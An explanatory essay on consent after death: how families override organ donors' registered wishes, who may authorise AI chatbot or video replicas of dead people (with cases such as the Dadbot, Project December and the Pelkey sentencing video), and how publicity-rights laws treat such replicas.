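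The family keeps some power because a registration takes effect only at death. While a patient is alive but unconscious, relatives usually decide whether to continue treatment, and donation after circulatory death depends on when treatment stops. Stein (2026) reports in *Are you an organ donor?* that American transplant teams are now allowed to raise donation before families have decided about treatment, which was previously forbidden. Relatives who hear about a registration earlier have more time to absorb it, but they may also suspect that the prospect of donation influences the hospital's advice about treatment.

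A procurement organization, the regional body that recovers organs, can also back down when a grieving family objects. In November 2026, one apparently went to court instead, over Emanise Timothee, who had registered as a donor in New York in 2016. *Judge Orders Brain-Dead Woman Kept Alive to Take Her Organs* (Smith, 2026) presents the case as an organization suing to force a family to donate. Smith is a critic of transplant practice writing for a campaign site, and the title's "kept alive" is loaded, since American law treats a brain-dead person as dead. The dispute still shows that enforcing a donor's registration requires a hospital to keep the body on a ventilator, against the family's wishes, while lawyers argue.

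Spain has had an opt-out law since 1979 and has the world's highest rate of deceased donation, yet doctors there still consult the family. *Promoting and Supporting Positive Conversations and Knowledge Mobilisation About Organ Donation* (2025), a paper on British efforts to raise consent, credits Spain's success to clinical leadership, logistics, intensive care beds and staff training, as well as to the law, which took about ten years to show effects. The paper attributes a gradual decline in Spanish family refusals partly to families talking more about their wishes. Because Spain did not get its results by overruling relatives, its record is poor evidence for doing so.

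New Zealand relies on the family's agreement. The word "donor" on a driving licence records what the person wanted, but staff still ask the relatives. According to Organ Donation New Zealand's *Life-changing impact of organ and tissue donation highlighted in 2025 annual review*, 498 people died in 2025 in circumstances that might have allowed donation. Staff discussed it with the families of 36.9% of them (about 184), and 38.6% of those families (about 71) agreed. Sixty people became donors, each "with the support of their whānau", the Māori word for extended family. These figures don't show whether many of the families who refused were going against a known wish.

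If Helen had registered and her husband objected, an American procurement organization or a British team could lawfully proceed. The American organization might do so, but the British team almost certainly would not. In New Zealand, staff would treat her husband's answer as the decision.

### How often families override

The overall consent rate is a poor guide to how often families override patients, because it combines families who knew the patient wanted to donate, families who had to guess, and families who were passing on the patient's refusal. The 2024/25 audit can be used to separate these groups. The last row and some of the other totals below are calculated from its percentages.

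| The patient's known wishes | Families asked | Agreed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to donate | 1,292 | 1,117 (86.5%) | 175 (13.5%) |
| No decision, deemed consent applied | 1,003 | 483 (48%) | 520 (52%) |
| No decision, deemed consent did not apply | About 300 | 113 (38%) | About 187 (62%) |
| Did not want to donate | About 316 | 0 | About 316 |

Families therefore overrode about one known wish in seven. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Potential Donor Audit* gives 173 overrides for the same year instead of 175, a negligible difference. In about a quarter of all refusals, the relative had not wanted to donate, so the system worked as intended.

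Families overrode about 6% of known wishes to donate after brain death and 18% after circulatory death. They also seem to have overridden registered decisions more often than spoken ones, at about 14% against 7%, although the 7% figure is based on only about nine refusals. (The audit report's text puts the number of overridden registrations at 116, but its table implies about 166.) The lower rate for spoken wishes is unsurprising, because staff usually learn of them from the family, and a family that means to refuse has little reason to mention them.

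For 2025/26, the agency reports 167 overrides and says that almost 90% of families supported donation when they knew the person's wishes, but it does not give the number of such families. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Actual and Potential Deceased Organ Donation* gives figures for the first half of that year, when 552 families agreed, or 89% of those who knew the patient had wanted to donate. That implies roughly 70 overrides, which would leave nearly 100 for October to March. Either many more registered patients died in those months or families became less willing to follow their wishes.

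Overrides do not explain the fall in British consent rates from 69% in 2020/21 to 57% in 2025/26. In the last of those years, overrides fell slightly, while refusals under deemed consent rose from 520 of 1,003 cases to 602 of 1,092 (55%). The agency counts both overrides and deemed-consent refusals when it says that families' refusals led to the loss of more than 2,000 transplant opportunities. Fewer than a quarter of these combined refusals went against a wish the dead person had expressed.

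The figures worsened in autumn 2026. On 21 September, the agency announced its first "urgent response", and its news page reported nine people dying every week. Hits Radio's *Health officials make plea after ‘sharp’ decline in organ donation* reports that deceased donation was 9% lower than a year earlier and that 8,700 people were waiting for a transplant. Fewer patients were eligible to donate and fewer families agreed, and the agency was still trying to find out why.

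Australia, where people opt in, appears to have a higher override rate than the UK. According to DonateLife's *The 2025 Australian donation and transplantation data is now available*, about two in ten families do not agree to donation even when their relative had registered. Australia's overall consent rate was 53%.

### Why families refuse

Staff record one main reason for each refusal. The audit does not separate overrides from other refusals, so the figures below cover all 1,198 families who refused in 2024/25.

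| Main reason | After brain death | After circulatory death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient had opted out or said they did not want to donate | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| The process would take too long | 14 | 173 | 187 |
| The family was unsure what the patient wanted | 34 | 110 | 144 |
| The patient had suffered enough | 26 | 82 | 108 |
| The family did not want surgery on the body | 39 | 68 | 107 |
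| Religious or cultural beliefs | 46 | 39 | 85 |
| Strong refusal that staff did not probe | 22 | 40 | 62 |
| The family was divided | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Other reasons | 51 | 120 | 171 |

Only 23 of these families gave opposition to donation in principle as their main reason, and only one suspected that doctors had limited treatment in order to get organs. The largest difference between the two routes is the time involved. One in five refusals after circulatory death came from a family who found the process too long, compared with one in 25 after brain death. Relatives on the circulatory route have often accepted that the patient will die and then learn that donation means waiting while the agency finds recipients and a surgical team travels to the hospital. Even then, the patient may not die quickly enough for the organs to be usable. In 2024/25, donation did not go ahead for 27% of families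 who agreed on this route, compared with 7% after brain death.

These delays probably explain many of the overrides too, since families override three times as often in donation after circulatory death. A wife who knows that her husband wanted to donate may still be unable to face another night beside his bed.

The consent rate is also higher for white patients (63%) than for patients from ethnic minorities (33%). The audit does not show how much of this gap comes from override and how much from differences in registration.

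### Why doctors defer

Doctors could lawfully proceed against a family's objection, but they have practical reasons not to. They need the relatives' account of the patient's medical, travel and sexual history, and an angry family may withhold it or give it carelessly. The staff are also looking after the relatives, who are in the room, while the potential recipients are strangers elsewhere.

Staff may also worry about public trust in the whole system. NHS Blood and Transplant's *International experts advise on action to support more families to say yes* (2026), which announced the findings of a joint working group with the government, says that the pandemic had a lasting effect on attitudes to the NHS and end-of-life care. A hospital that took a patient's organs over her children's protests could expect press coverage.

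In 2016, the agency admitted that its own way of approaching families, and the forms it asked them to complete, might lead them to think that the decision was theirs. A family that has to sign a consent form can reasonably assume that it is free to refuse.

### Whether families should have the last word

Opponents of override argue that the person's own decision should stand. People register so that their relatives will not have to decide, and they cannot rely on this if relatives can ignore the register. Most of the public seems to agree. In the survey the agency published in 2016, 73% of 2,072 UK adults said their next of kin should not be able to overrule their decision to donate, and 11% said they should. However, the question asked people to imagine being the donor, and some might answer differently as the grieving relative.

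Registration is often a hasty, poorly informed decision, but this does little to support the family's veto. Registering takes two minutes, and a person can do it decades before death without learning that donation may mean hours of waiting for the family. Smith (2026), in *Do Organ-Procurement Organizations Own Donors’ Bodies?*, similarly asks whether American donors know that a procurement organization could in effect gain control of their bodies. These are fair criticisms of how registers inform people, especially if a court will enforce the decision. But relatives deciding at a bedside have less time and are in a worse state to think, and most of them have never read about donation either.

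Relatives may know of wishes that the register doesn't record. If Helen registered as a donor in 2010 and told her daughter last month that she had changed her mind, the newer wish should count, and following it is not a family override. But a daughter who hates the idea of surgery could invent such a conversation, and staff would have no good way to tell. They can at least ask what Helen said and when, which is a different question from whether the family agrees to donation.

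The argument from distress is harder to answer. Helen is dead, but her children will remember how she died for the rest of their lives. Supporters of override think the children's distress should outweigh a wish that Helen can no longer see fulfilled. But the patients on the waiting list and their families are alive too. In 2025/26, 434 people died waiting, and another 899 came off the list because their health had deteriorated.

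The agency's total overstates the number of transplants at stake because it assumes three organs per donor and that every agreement leads to a donation. If about three-quarters of the 167 overridden patients had become donors, there would have been about 125 more donors. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026), 1,429 deceased donors provided 3,649 transplants that year, or about 2.5 each. Ending override would therefore have added a little over 300 transplants, about 9% more. This rough estimate is probably high, because most overrides happen on the circulatory route, where donors tend to give fewer organs.

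Supporters of the present practice say that forcing donations through would lose more organs than it gained, because frightened people would leave the register and other families would refuse. On the same figures, a fall of about five percentage points in the overall consent rate would cancel the gain. Nobody knows whether that would happen, but it is plausible, since consent has fallen by 12 points in five years without any such policy. There is weak evidence from Ireland that the loss might be smaller. *Almost 65,000 people add names to opt-out register for organ donation* (Mc Donagh, 2026) reports that 36,687 people opted out in the first ten days of the country's deemed consent law, in June 2025, but that the rate then slowed considerably. The total after a year was under 2% of adults. However, changing a default is a much milder step than publicly overruling a family.

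The agency says some families who override a decision later regret it. This supports giving families time and good information, but the evidence is anecdotal, and there is no comparable count of families who regretted agreeing.

The family's claim is stronger under deemed consent, because the dead person made no decision and the law presumes one. The paper on British consent notes that England's law took effect during the pandemic, without its planned publicity, and that many people still do not know about it. Silence from someone who had never heard of the rule is almost no evidence of what they wanted, so a relative's honest guess may be better. The combined total counts refusals in these cases together with overrides of registered donors, which obscures an important difference.

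Registers could remove some of the disagreement by asking people, when they sign up, whether their family may overrule them. The 11% who would accept this could say so, and families could then follow the person's wishes either way. If the person had explicitly said no, the family would have a much weaker case for refusing donation, and the doctor a much stronger case for proceeding. The British register already lets people appoint someone to decide for them, but it does not let them rule out a family override.

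### What reduces override

Specialist nurses appear to make the largest difference. In 2024/25, 63% of families agreed to donation when one was present and 9% when none was. The 239 conversations without a nurse include 30 held only to confirm that the patient had opted out and 18 more in which the family had already refused. Excluding these raises the rate only to about 11%. Doctors may also be more likely to go ahead without a nurse when they expect a refusal, so the nurse's presence probably doesn't explain all of the remaining gap.

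These figures cover consent in general. For overrides specifically, the Scottish Government's *Donation and Transplantation Plan 2021 to 2026* (2025) credits its specialist requesters, nurses trained to discuss donation with families, with reducing the number. The update also reports that family support for known wishes in Scotland fell from 89% to 83% in a year, so the effect is either small or fragile.

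In 2016, the agency considered giving families a leaflet explaining that the consent was the dead person's own, asking them for medical information without asking them to confirm consent, and having them give their reasons for overriding on a form, as Scotland already did. The second change goes furthest, because it brings the British conversation close to the American one without changing the law. Families overrode more than 500 registered decisions between April 2010 and January 2016, or about 90 a year, compared with about 166 in 2024/25. The register grew from 22 million people to nearly 29 million in the meantime, and the definitions may differ, so the rate may have changed less than the count.

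Changing the default has not reduced refusals by itself. The working group concluded that the opt-out laws were not enough to raise consent, although NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), presenting at the report's launch, called it "very unlikely" that they had caused the decline. In May 2026, eleven months after Ireland's new law began, the Irish Kidney Association (2026) reported that donation there had fallen to its lowest level in five years.

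Campaigns encourage people to tell their relatives in advance whether they want to donate. Family support for donation was 86.5% when the person's wishes were known and 48% under deemed consent, which appears to be strong evidence for this approach, although some of the gap must arise because people who register are more likely to have relatives who favour donation anyway. The paper on British consent describes a short film for NHS staff that prompted 51% of those who answered a follow-up questionnaire to talk to their families about donation. The questionnaire was given five days later to people who already supported donation almost unanimously, and the researchers did not measure whether any family later behaved differently.

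The working group's proposals include a plan by NHS Blood and Transplant to keep in touch with people after they register. At present, a nurse may have to show a family a decision made fifteen years ago that they have never heard of. If Helen had confirmed her decision last year and been prompted to tell her husband, he would have less reason to doubt it. The plan would not shorten his wait at the hospital, and the wait may matter more to families in cases of donation after circulatory death.

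## Permission to build a replica of a dead person

Before British surgeons remove an organ for donation, a nurse checks any decision the patient recorded and talks to the family. By contrast, someone who wants to build a replica of a dead person usually needs only the person's data and a service that will accept it. In practice, permission comes from whoever starts the project. This may be the dying person, a mourner, a family that wants to make a public statement, or a stranger.

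### Taking part while alive

The journalist James Vlahos began recording his father John's life story after John learned that he was terminally ill. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes how about twelve hour-long interviews became 200 pages of transcript and then a chatbot, the "Dadbot." Vlahos wrote its dialogue by hand. The software matched a user's words to branches he had prepared, which contained his father's stories, jokes, songs and recordings, so the bot could say little that did not come from the interviews or from Vlahos himself. If he had prepared no answer, the gap was often obvious. John clearly took part willingly, and there is no record of anyone objecting, but there is also no record of John setting out what the bot could be used for or who should control it later.

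Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, made a replica of himself with the company Eternos. He recorded 300 phrases so that software could copy his voice, and answered questions about his life and views. Eternos combined its own model with language models from other firms. The replica can answer questions that nobody asked Bommer, so he agreed to it without being able to approve each sentence it would produce.

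According to a German newspaper report that Shi and DiFranzo cite, the replica would belong to Bommer's wife, who could decide whether to delete it. She was unsure whether she would use it at all, which is not an objection but shows that his consent could not settle that question for her.

### A mourner with private messages

Joshua Barbeau used the website Project December to simulate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, eight years after her death. He supplied old texts, Facebook messages and a short description of her. The site used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to generate new messages in her style. Because he supplied so little material, most of the content of the simulation's replies must have come from what GPT-3 had already learned about how people talk, or from Barbeau's description.

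No public record shows that Pereira agreed or that her family objected. Barbeau's authority came from having the messages and knowing her well. This made him a good judge of whether the simulation sounded like her, but gave him no evidence that she would have wanted it.

Spitale and Germani recount that OpenAI cut off Project December's access to GPT-3, citing concern about bots that mimic real people without their explicit consent. By 2023, however, OpenAI's policy accepted a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody" as an alternative to consent, so a mourner could simulate a private person who had never been asked, as long as nobody was misled. Project December moved to its own models and still offers to simulate the dead for a small fee. A company's refusal can stop a builder only while the builder depends on that company's model, and capable models are now free to download.

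### A family speaking in public

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, another driver, in a road-rage incident in Arizona in November 2021. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court.

*'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports that the likeness drew on family photographs and a YouTube video. Wales wrote the script. The AI video opened with a statement, quoted in WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, that this was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI, so the people in the room knew it was not a recording.

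Wales told a Harvard audience that she had left out anything she was not sure her brother, Pelkey, would say. She did not have him forgive Horcasitas, his killer, because she did not know whether he would have. The script did have him say that he believed in forgiveness and that in another life the two men "probably could have been friends." ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that the judge, Todd Lang, then praised Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness," which Wales says she had deliberately left out. Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecutors had sought.

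Arizona lets victims give their statements in any digital format, according to The Copper Courier. The docket in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* lists Wales, by her initials, as a crime victim, so the law gave her a right to tell the court about her own loss. She also used that right to speak as her brother, apparently without having to show that he would have wanted this.

Maura Grossman, a University of Waterloo professor who studies AI in the courts, told OPB in *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025) that she saw no major legal or ethical problem with the video of Chris Pelkey, partly because it was shown to a judge and not a jury. Horcasitas's lawyer filed notice of an appeal within hours and called the video "inauthentic" in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism*. The state and the family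 replied that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos shown at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

In September 2026, the appeals court ordered a new sentencing because the AI-generated Pelkey video was not reliable, CBS News reports in *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. The conviction stands. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, quotes the court's comparison with an earlier murder case, in which the judge had seen photographs of a police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs were nearly prejudicial, but they showed a real event, whereas the Pelkey video "does not reflect actual events."

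The ruling protects the defendant rather than Pelkey. Its reasoning would still have applied if Pelkey had signed a document authorizing the video, because the words would still have been invented. Wales now expects to read the script aloud herself before the same judge, and says this would be lawful.

The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, created an AI version of him and at first used it privately to hear his voice again. In 2025, the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it publicly as part of the parents' campaign for gun control. Their son had no part in either decision. An interview also gives the family less control than a script does, because they cannot choose all of the software's words in advance.

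### Strangers

Character.AI lets users create chatbots based on fictional or real people. One user, without consent, made a chatbot that impersonated Jennifer Crecente, a young murder victim. van Kempen and colleagues say that it drew on her "digital presence," but do not specify which material. Such a chatbot needs little more than a description, so its replies may draw on almost nothing she wrote. After a public outcry, the company acknowledged that the chatbot had broken its policies. Its formal takedown process handles copyright complaints, so it is of little use to a family objecting to the use of a dead woman's name and character.

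The Chinese singer Qiao Renliang left far more public material. In March 2024, synthetic videos of him and other dead celebrities spread on short-video platforms, and in one of them he greeted his fans. Spitale and Germani attribute the video to fans. His father said nobody had consulted the family and he wanted it removed, and his parents said it "exposed scars." Some makers may have meant well, but Chinese reporters also found that such videos had become a business, with paid courses on how to make them. The content was later reported removed, but Shi and DiFranzo could not confirm that every platform had removed it or blocked new uploads of it.

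### What services tell the public

The companies that sell replicas could also check permission. Shi and DiFranzo audited 93 products to find out what these companies say about it. They read the public material a prospective customer or worried relative could find, such as home pages, terms, privacy policies, help pages and app-store listings. They did not open accounts, upload data or send complaints. One main coder classified each product on points such as how it verifies the represented person's agreement and what it offers someone who objects. They called information "thin" if it was missing, vague or generic, or if it left the matter to whoever made a request.

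| Information coded as thin | Services for the human dead (53) | General persona and voice tools (23) | Pet memorials (17) | All (93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed, or had authority to | 51 | 14 | 17 | 82 |
| How to object, and what happens then | 49 | 18 | 15 | 82 |
| What the output is based on | 19 | 19 | 6 | 44 |

Products differed in how they established that the represented person had agreed. In 14, the person recorded or created the material while alive. Another 11 described an identity check, and three relied on a contract with an organization. Of the other 65, which gave little information on verification, 53 took the uploader's word and 12 were unclear. Information on consent or authority was thin for 82 products, a count that also includes those whose pages give too little information about disagreements among relatives or, for pets, fellow carers.

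Many of the 93 products do not build persona replicas. The first column includes 24 static memorial sites, which display photographs and tributes and were all thin on consent. Removing them leaves 29 services for the human dead, 27 of them thin on consent. The problem is therefore at least as common among the products most relevant here, though the group is small.

Nobody independently repeated the coding, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. When Shi and DiFranzo dropped the 20 products they were least sure about, 64 of the remaining 73 were still thin on consent, almost the same proportion as before. This makes it less likely that a few obscure websites produced the result, but it does not test the coder's judgement. The search was mainly in English, so it provides little evidence about China or South Korea, where the business is well established.

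The audit's largest limitation is that it doesn't show whether a company asks much more once a customer signs up, or handles complaints well in private. Shi and DiFranzo accept this but point out that relatives who are not customers can see only the public pages. The audit is therefore good evidence of what an outsider can find out but weak evidence of how companies behave.

### Donors, recipients and interactants

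*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) distinguishes three roles in building a replica. The **data donor** is the person whose data is used to build it. The **data recipient** holds that data after the donor's death. The **service interactant** is the person meant to use the replica. One person can have two of these roles, as Barbeau did when he supplied the messages and then talked to the replica.

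"Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars" proposes a principle of mutual consent, under which both the person whose data is used and the person who will talk to the replica should agree. The second person should agree explicitly, before a company introduces them to the replica. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a dying father who secretly makes a replica of himself and names his two adult children as its users. After the funeral, both receive a link. His daughter finds the replica comforting at first and then exhausting. His son ignores the link and gets a stream of reminders, some written by the replica.

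The principle is easier to apply to interactants than to donors, because interactants are alive and the company has to contact them anyway. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a company could hardly verify a dead donor's consent, and partly for that reason they reject an outright ban on re-creating relatives without it. They suggest that services ask the recipient questions while the replica is being made, such as whether the dead person ever talked about how they would like to be remembered. Such questions might make a thoughtful builder stop, but the only person answering them is the one who wants the replica.

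| Replica | Did the donor agree? | Who held the data? | Who was it for, and did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dadbot | Yes, by giving the interviews | His son | His son and family; no known objection |
| Bommer | Yes | Bommer, his family and Eternos | His family; his wife was unsure |
| Jessica Pereira | No record of it | Barbeau | Barbeau, who chose it |
| Pelkey | No record of it | His sister and family | The judge, who welcomed it, and Horcasitas, who appealed |
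| Crecente | No | The chatbot's creator | Any user of the site |
| Qiao | No | Anyone with his public recordings | Fans; his parents objected |

The role-based model works best for private replicas. It fits the Pelkey and Qiao videos poorly, because nobody could converse with either and the people most affected were not the intended users. Qiao's parents were neither data recipients in any useful sense nor interactants, yet they had the clearest complaint of anyone in the six cases. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska address such cases with a separate recommendation that replicas stay off social media and other public digital spaces unless they represent historical figures. That would rule out the Qiao videos but would not obviously cover the Pelkey video, which was shown in a courtroom.

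### Who made it and who authorized it

Morris and Brubaker classify replicas by who creates them. People create first-party replicas of themselves and third-party replicas of others. A third party may have a personal connection to the dead person, a financial one (as an employer or estate would), or none. The dead person may have authorized a third-party replica, for example in a will.

Bommer's replica is plainly first-party, and the four made without the person's agreement are plainly third-party and unauthorized. The Dadbot is harder to classify because the son built it, which makes it third-party, but the father's role was much closer to Bommer's than to Pereira's. Whether the person agreed therefore matters more than who built the replica, and the first-party label is useful mainly because it usually implies agreement.

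Creating an AI version of oneself may not imply consent to its use after death. Morris and Brubaker expect some people to create AI versions of themselves for everyday purposes, such as answering routine email, which then continue after they die. Someone who let a program decline meetings in her style has not thereby agreed to let it console her grandchildren after she dies. Spitale and Germani similarly argue that a person may be happy for relatives to read her diary after her death, but not for software to use it to write new statements in her name.

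The unauthorized third-party category is also too broad to settle much, because it groups Barbeau, who talked to his simulation alone, with whoever made the Crecente chatbot. Considering the builder's relationship to the dead person distinguishes the two cases, but a close relationship does not guarantee that others who were close to the person will approve. The software developer Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from text messages her friend Roman had sent her and released it publicly, and his friends and family were divided about it.

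### When siblings disagree

Suppose Helen Marsh's son wants to build a replica of her from the family's messages, but his sister objects. If the dispute were over Helen's tissue, the law would determine whose permission was enough, and there would be a single decision about whether surgeons should remove it. But each child who has the messages could build a replica. Morris and Brubaker note that one dead person might end up with several replicas, by design or because several people each made their own.

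Mutual consent protects the daughter as a possible user. The service should not introduce her to the replica without her agreement, and her brother should not be able to sign her up. But mutual consent gives her no say over whether he talks to the replica himself. That may be reasonable if he keeps it private on his phone. It is much less satisfactory if he shows it to her children or plays it at a family wedding, because she would have to avoid her relatives to avoid the replica.

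The distinction between first-party and third-party creation helps if Helen left a decision. If she made the replica herself, her daughter is objecting to Helen's own choice and can decline to use the replica. If Helen refused in writing, her son has no authority from her to make one. Here Helen said nothing, so her son's replica is third-party and unauthorized. The classification doesn't favor either sibling, because both have a personal connection to their mother and neither has her permission.

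Spitale and Germani list "family or estate stewardship" as one feature of an acceptable replica. This assumes that the family can agree. Helen's husband is her executor, so the family and the estate could give three different answers.

In practice, the son would probably win because he only needs to upload the messages, while his sister would have to find a way to object. Of the 93 products that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 52 had a general reporting form, 12 had only an email address, and 18 showed no way to report a problem. The other 11 described a clearer process for impersonation or takedown requests. With a general form, she may not know whether the company will pause the replica while it considers her complaint, or what evidence it wants.

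### The other half of the conversation

The daughter can also object on her own behalf, because she wrote a third of the messages. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska describe the donor as the person whose data is used. They mean the dead person, but the definition also fits her. If she counts as a donor, mutual consent would require her agreement before her brother uploaded anything she had written, and likewise the agreement of every friend, neighbour and cousin whose messages are in the archive.

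Barbeau's case raises this problem least, since the private messages he used were presumably ones he had exchanged with Pereira, and he could consent for his own half. Helen's son can do the same only for his conversations with his mother. If he used a family group chat, he would be deciding for the other members too.

Leaving out the daughter's messages works badly as a compromise. Many of Helen's answers make no sense without the questions, and a model trained on them would learn less about how she responded to people. Her replies can also reveal what her daughter wrote. "I'm so sorry about the baby" discloses a miscarriage even if the message before it is gone. The service would have to remove some of Helen's words too, and someone would have to read the archive to decide which ones.

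First-party creation does not solve this. If Helen had uploaded her own phone before she died, she would have authorized the use of her own words, but the upload would also have included her daughter's. Interviews recorded to build a replica, like those John Vlahos and Michael Bommer gave, avoid most of the difficulty. They can still contain stories about other people, but not those people's private messages. They also take time and planning, so they aren't an option for anyone who dies without warning, as Pelkey did.

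## Laws on digital replicas of the dead

Someone who builds a replica and talks to it in private rarely breaks any law. Publishing one is riskier, because in some places heirs inherit rights to a dead person's face and voice and can sue anyone who uses them without permission. Since 2024, American legislators have been extending those rights to AI replicas. The new laws vary widely in whom they protect, and those in the two largest entertainment states do not cover most people who die.

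### How the right came to outlast death

The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, image and other marks of identity. The term comes from *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps*, a 1953 case between two chewing-gum companies in which a US federal appeals court held that a baseball player could sell a company the exclusive use of his picture. Privacy claims normally ended at death, since nobody else could feel the intrusion, but a right that people could sell looked more like property, which passes to heirs.

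American courts disagreed about whether the right of publicity survived a person's death. In 1979, California's Supreme Court ruled that the heirs of Bela Lugosi, who played Count Dracula, could not control the use of his likeness because the right had died with him. The state's legislature then created an inheritable right, which took effect in 1985. In Tennessee, after Elvis Presley's death, a federal court ruled against the company that had bought the rights to his image. The legislature then made such rights inheritable in 1984. In Georgia, Martin Luther King Jr.'s heirs sued a company that sold plastic busts of him, and in 1982 the state's highest court held that his right of publicity had passed to them even though he had never made money from it.

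New York's statute protecting dead performers did not take effect until 2021, according to the law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp. In nearly all these places, the pressure for legislation came from the heirs and business partners of famous people, which helps explain why commercial value still matters so much.

### Where the laws stand

| Law | Status | Whose likeness | How long after death |
|---|---|---|---|
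| California, AB 1836 | In force since January 2025 | People whose likeness had commercial value at death or because of it | 70 years |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Everyone | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues |
| New York, Civil Rights Law | Amended December 2025 | People with a commercially valuable likeness, and professional performers | 40 years under the 2021 statute |
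| US federal NO FAKES bill | Blocked in the Senate, September 2026 | Everyone | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |
| Denmark, copyright amendment | Government proposal of 2025 | Everyone | 50 years |
| China, Civil Code | In force since 2021 | Everyone | No fixed term, but close relatives must be alive to sue |

The NO FAKES bill would create the first national right of this kind in the United States. The version introduced in May 2026 was the fourth in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. The corresponding House committee had not yet taken it up, Donaldson noted in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's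 signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

If Congress passed the bill, it would override some state claims over replicas in films, songs and other expressive works, but not claims that existed on 2 January 2025. California's replica law took effect one day before that date, so claims under it would survive, as would claims under Tennessee's law. New York amended its law eleven months after that date, so performers' heirs there might have to rely on the narrower 2021 wording.

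### Who is protected

California's statute, as amended by the California Legislature's *AB 1836* (2024), protects a "deceased personality", meaning someone whose name, face, voice or signature had commercial value when they died or gained it because they died. New York uses nearly the same test, according to Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026), and also protects people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. New York's law covers people in either group only if their permanent home was in New York when they died.

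Governor Kathy Hochul said the New York amendment would prevent unauthorized commercial use of "a deceased individual's name or likeness", according to TheWrap's *NY Governor Signs AI Protection Bills Requiring Ad Transparency*. The amendment would do nothing for most New Yorkers' heirs.

The American law professor Victoria Haneman, who has proposed a right to delete dead people's data, reports a case in which a dead grandmother's image ended up in a dancing meme. The grandmother's face mattered to her family, but it presumably had no commercial value when she died. Her family might argue that it gained value when the meme became popular. That argument would probably fail in California, where the commercial value must exist at the time of death or arise because of the death, since here it would have come from the meme.

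Tennessee's law would give the same family more protection. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, added the voice to a statute that already gave every individual a property right in their name, photograph and likeness. The U.S. Senate's bill, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), also covers everyone. It defines an individual as "a human being, living or dead", and the right survives death whether or not the person ever profited from it. Under the bill, if the meme was a realistic animation, whoever inherited the grandmother's right could demand the meme's removal and sue the person who knowingly posted it without permission.

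Article 994 of China's Civil Code protects ordinary people differently, by letting a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over harm to the person's name, portrait, reputation or privacy. Other close relatives can sue if none of them is alive. The parents of the singer Qiao Renliang, who objected to synthetic videos of him, could have relied on this article without proving that his image had commercial value. China's 2023 rules on synthetic media are less useful here because they don't say who can consent for the dead. They require services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to obtain the separate consent of the person concerned.

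### Who holds the right

The American laws treat a person's likeness as property, so it passes to whoever inherits it under their will. In California, a clause leaving the rest of the estate to someone is enough to transfer the likeness, even if the will never mentions it.

If the person left no such instruction, California's statute divides the right among the family. If Helen Marsh had been a well-known television actress and had died there without a will, her husband would own half of the right and her son and daughter a quarter each. Only people who together own more than half can exercise it, so her husband would need either child's agreement to authorize a replica, and the two children would need his. If her will had left him everything, he could license her voice to a company even if both children objected.

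The NO FAKES bill has no such voting rule. State inheritance law would determine who owns the right, and the owners could license or sell it in writing. The bill does not specify whether one of several heirs to the right could authorize a replica that the others opposed.

A dead person's wishes have legal force only if she put them into a transfer or a contract. Neither California's statute nor the federal bill requires heirs to follow a refusal she expressed in a letter or in conversation. People can plan for this before they die. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, arranged for a foundation to receive the rights to his likeness and restricted their use for 25 years. Someone with less money could leave the right to the relative most likely to refuse permission for a replica.

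Under the bill, a licence from a living person can last no more than ten years and must describe the intended uses of the replica in reasonably specific terms. This is far more demanding than the single broad permission that biobanks collect. But if a licence covers a particular film or recording, the licensee can keep using that replica, within the licence's terms, after the licence ends.

### How long the right lasts

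A longer term of protection after death favours heirs over people who want to depict the past. The NO FAKES bill would make longer protection depend on whether the right is being used. Heirs would get the right for ten years. To keep it after that, the owner would have to show authorized public use of the dead person's voice or likeness during the previous two years, and do so again every five years, up to a maximum of 70 years after death.

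The committee's amendment made renewal much easier for entertainers' estates, because the continued sale of a recording in which the person can be recognized counts toward renewal. A singer's heirs could therefore renew for decades by leaving the old albums on sale, without approving any new projects.

Helen's family would have ten years in which to stop strangers from publishing replicas of her. To keep that power for longer, they would have to put her voice or face before the public, which a family that wants privacy would probably be very reluctant to do. Many of the people closest to her would still be alive when the protection ended.

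California avoids this problem with a fixed term of 70 years after death, but heirs cannot recover damages for any use that took place before they registered their claim with the state. A studio's lawyers will know about this rule, but an actor's family may not.

### Which uses need permission

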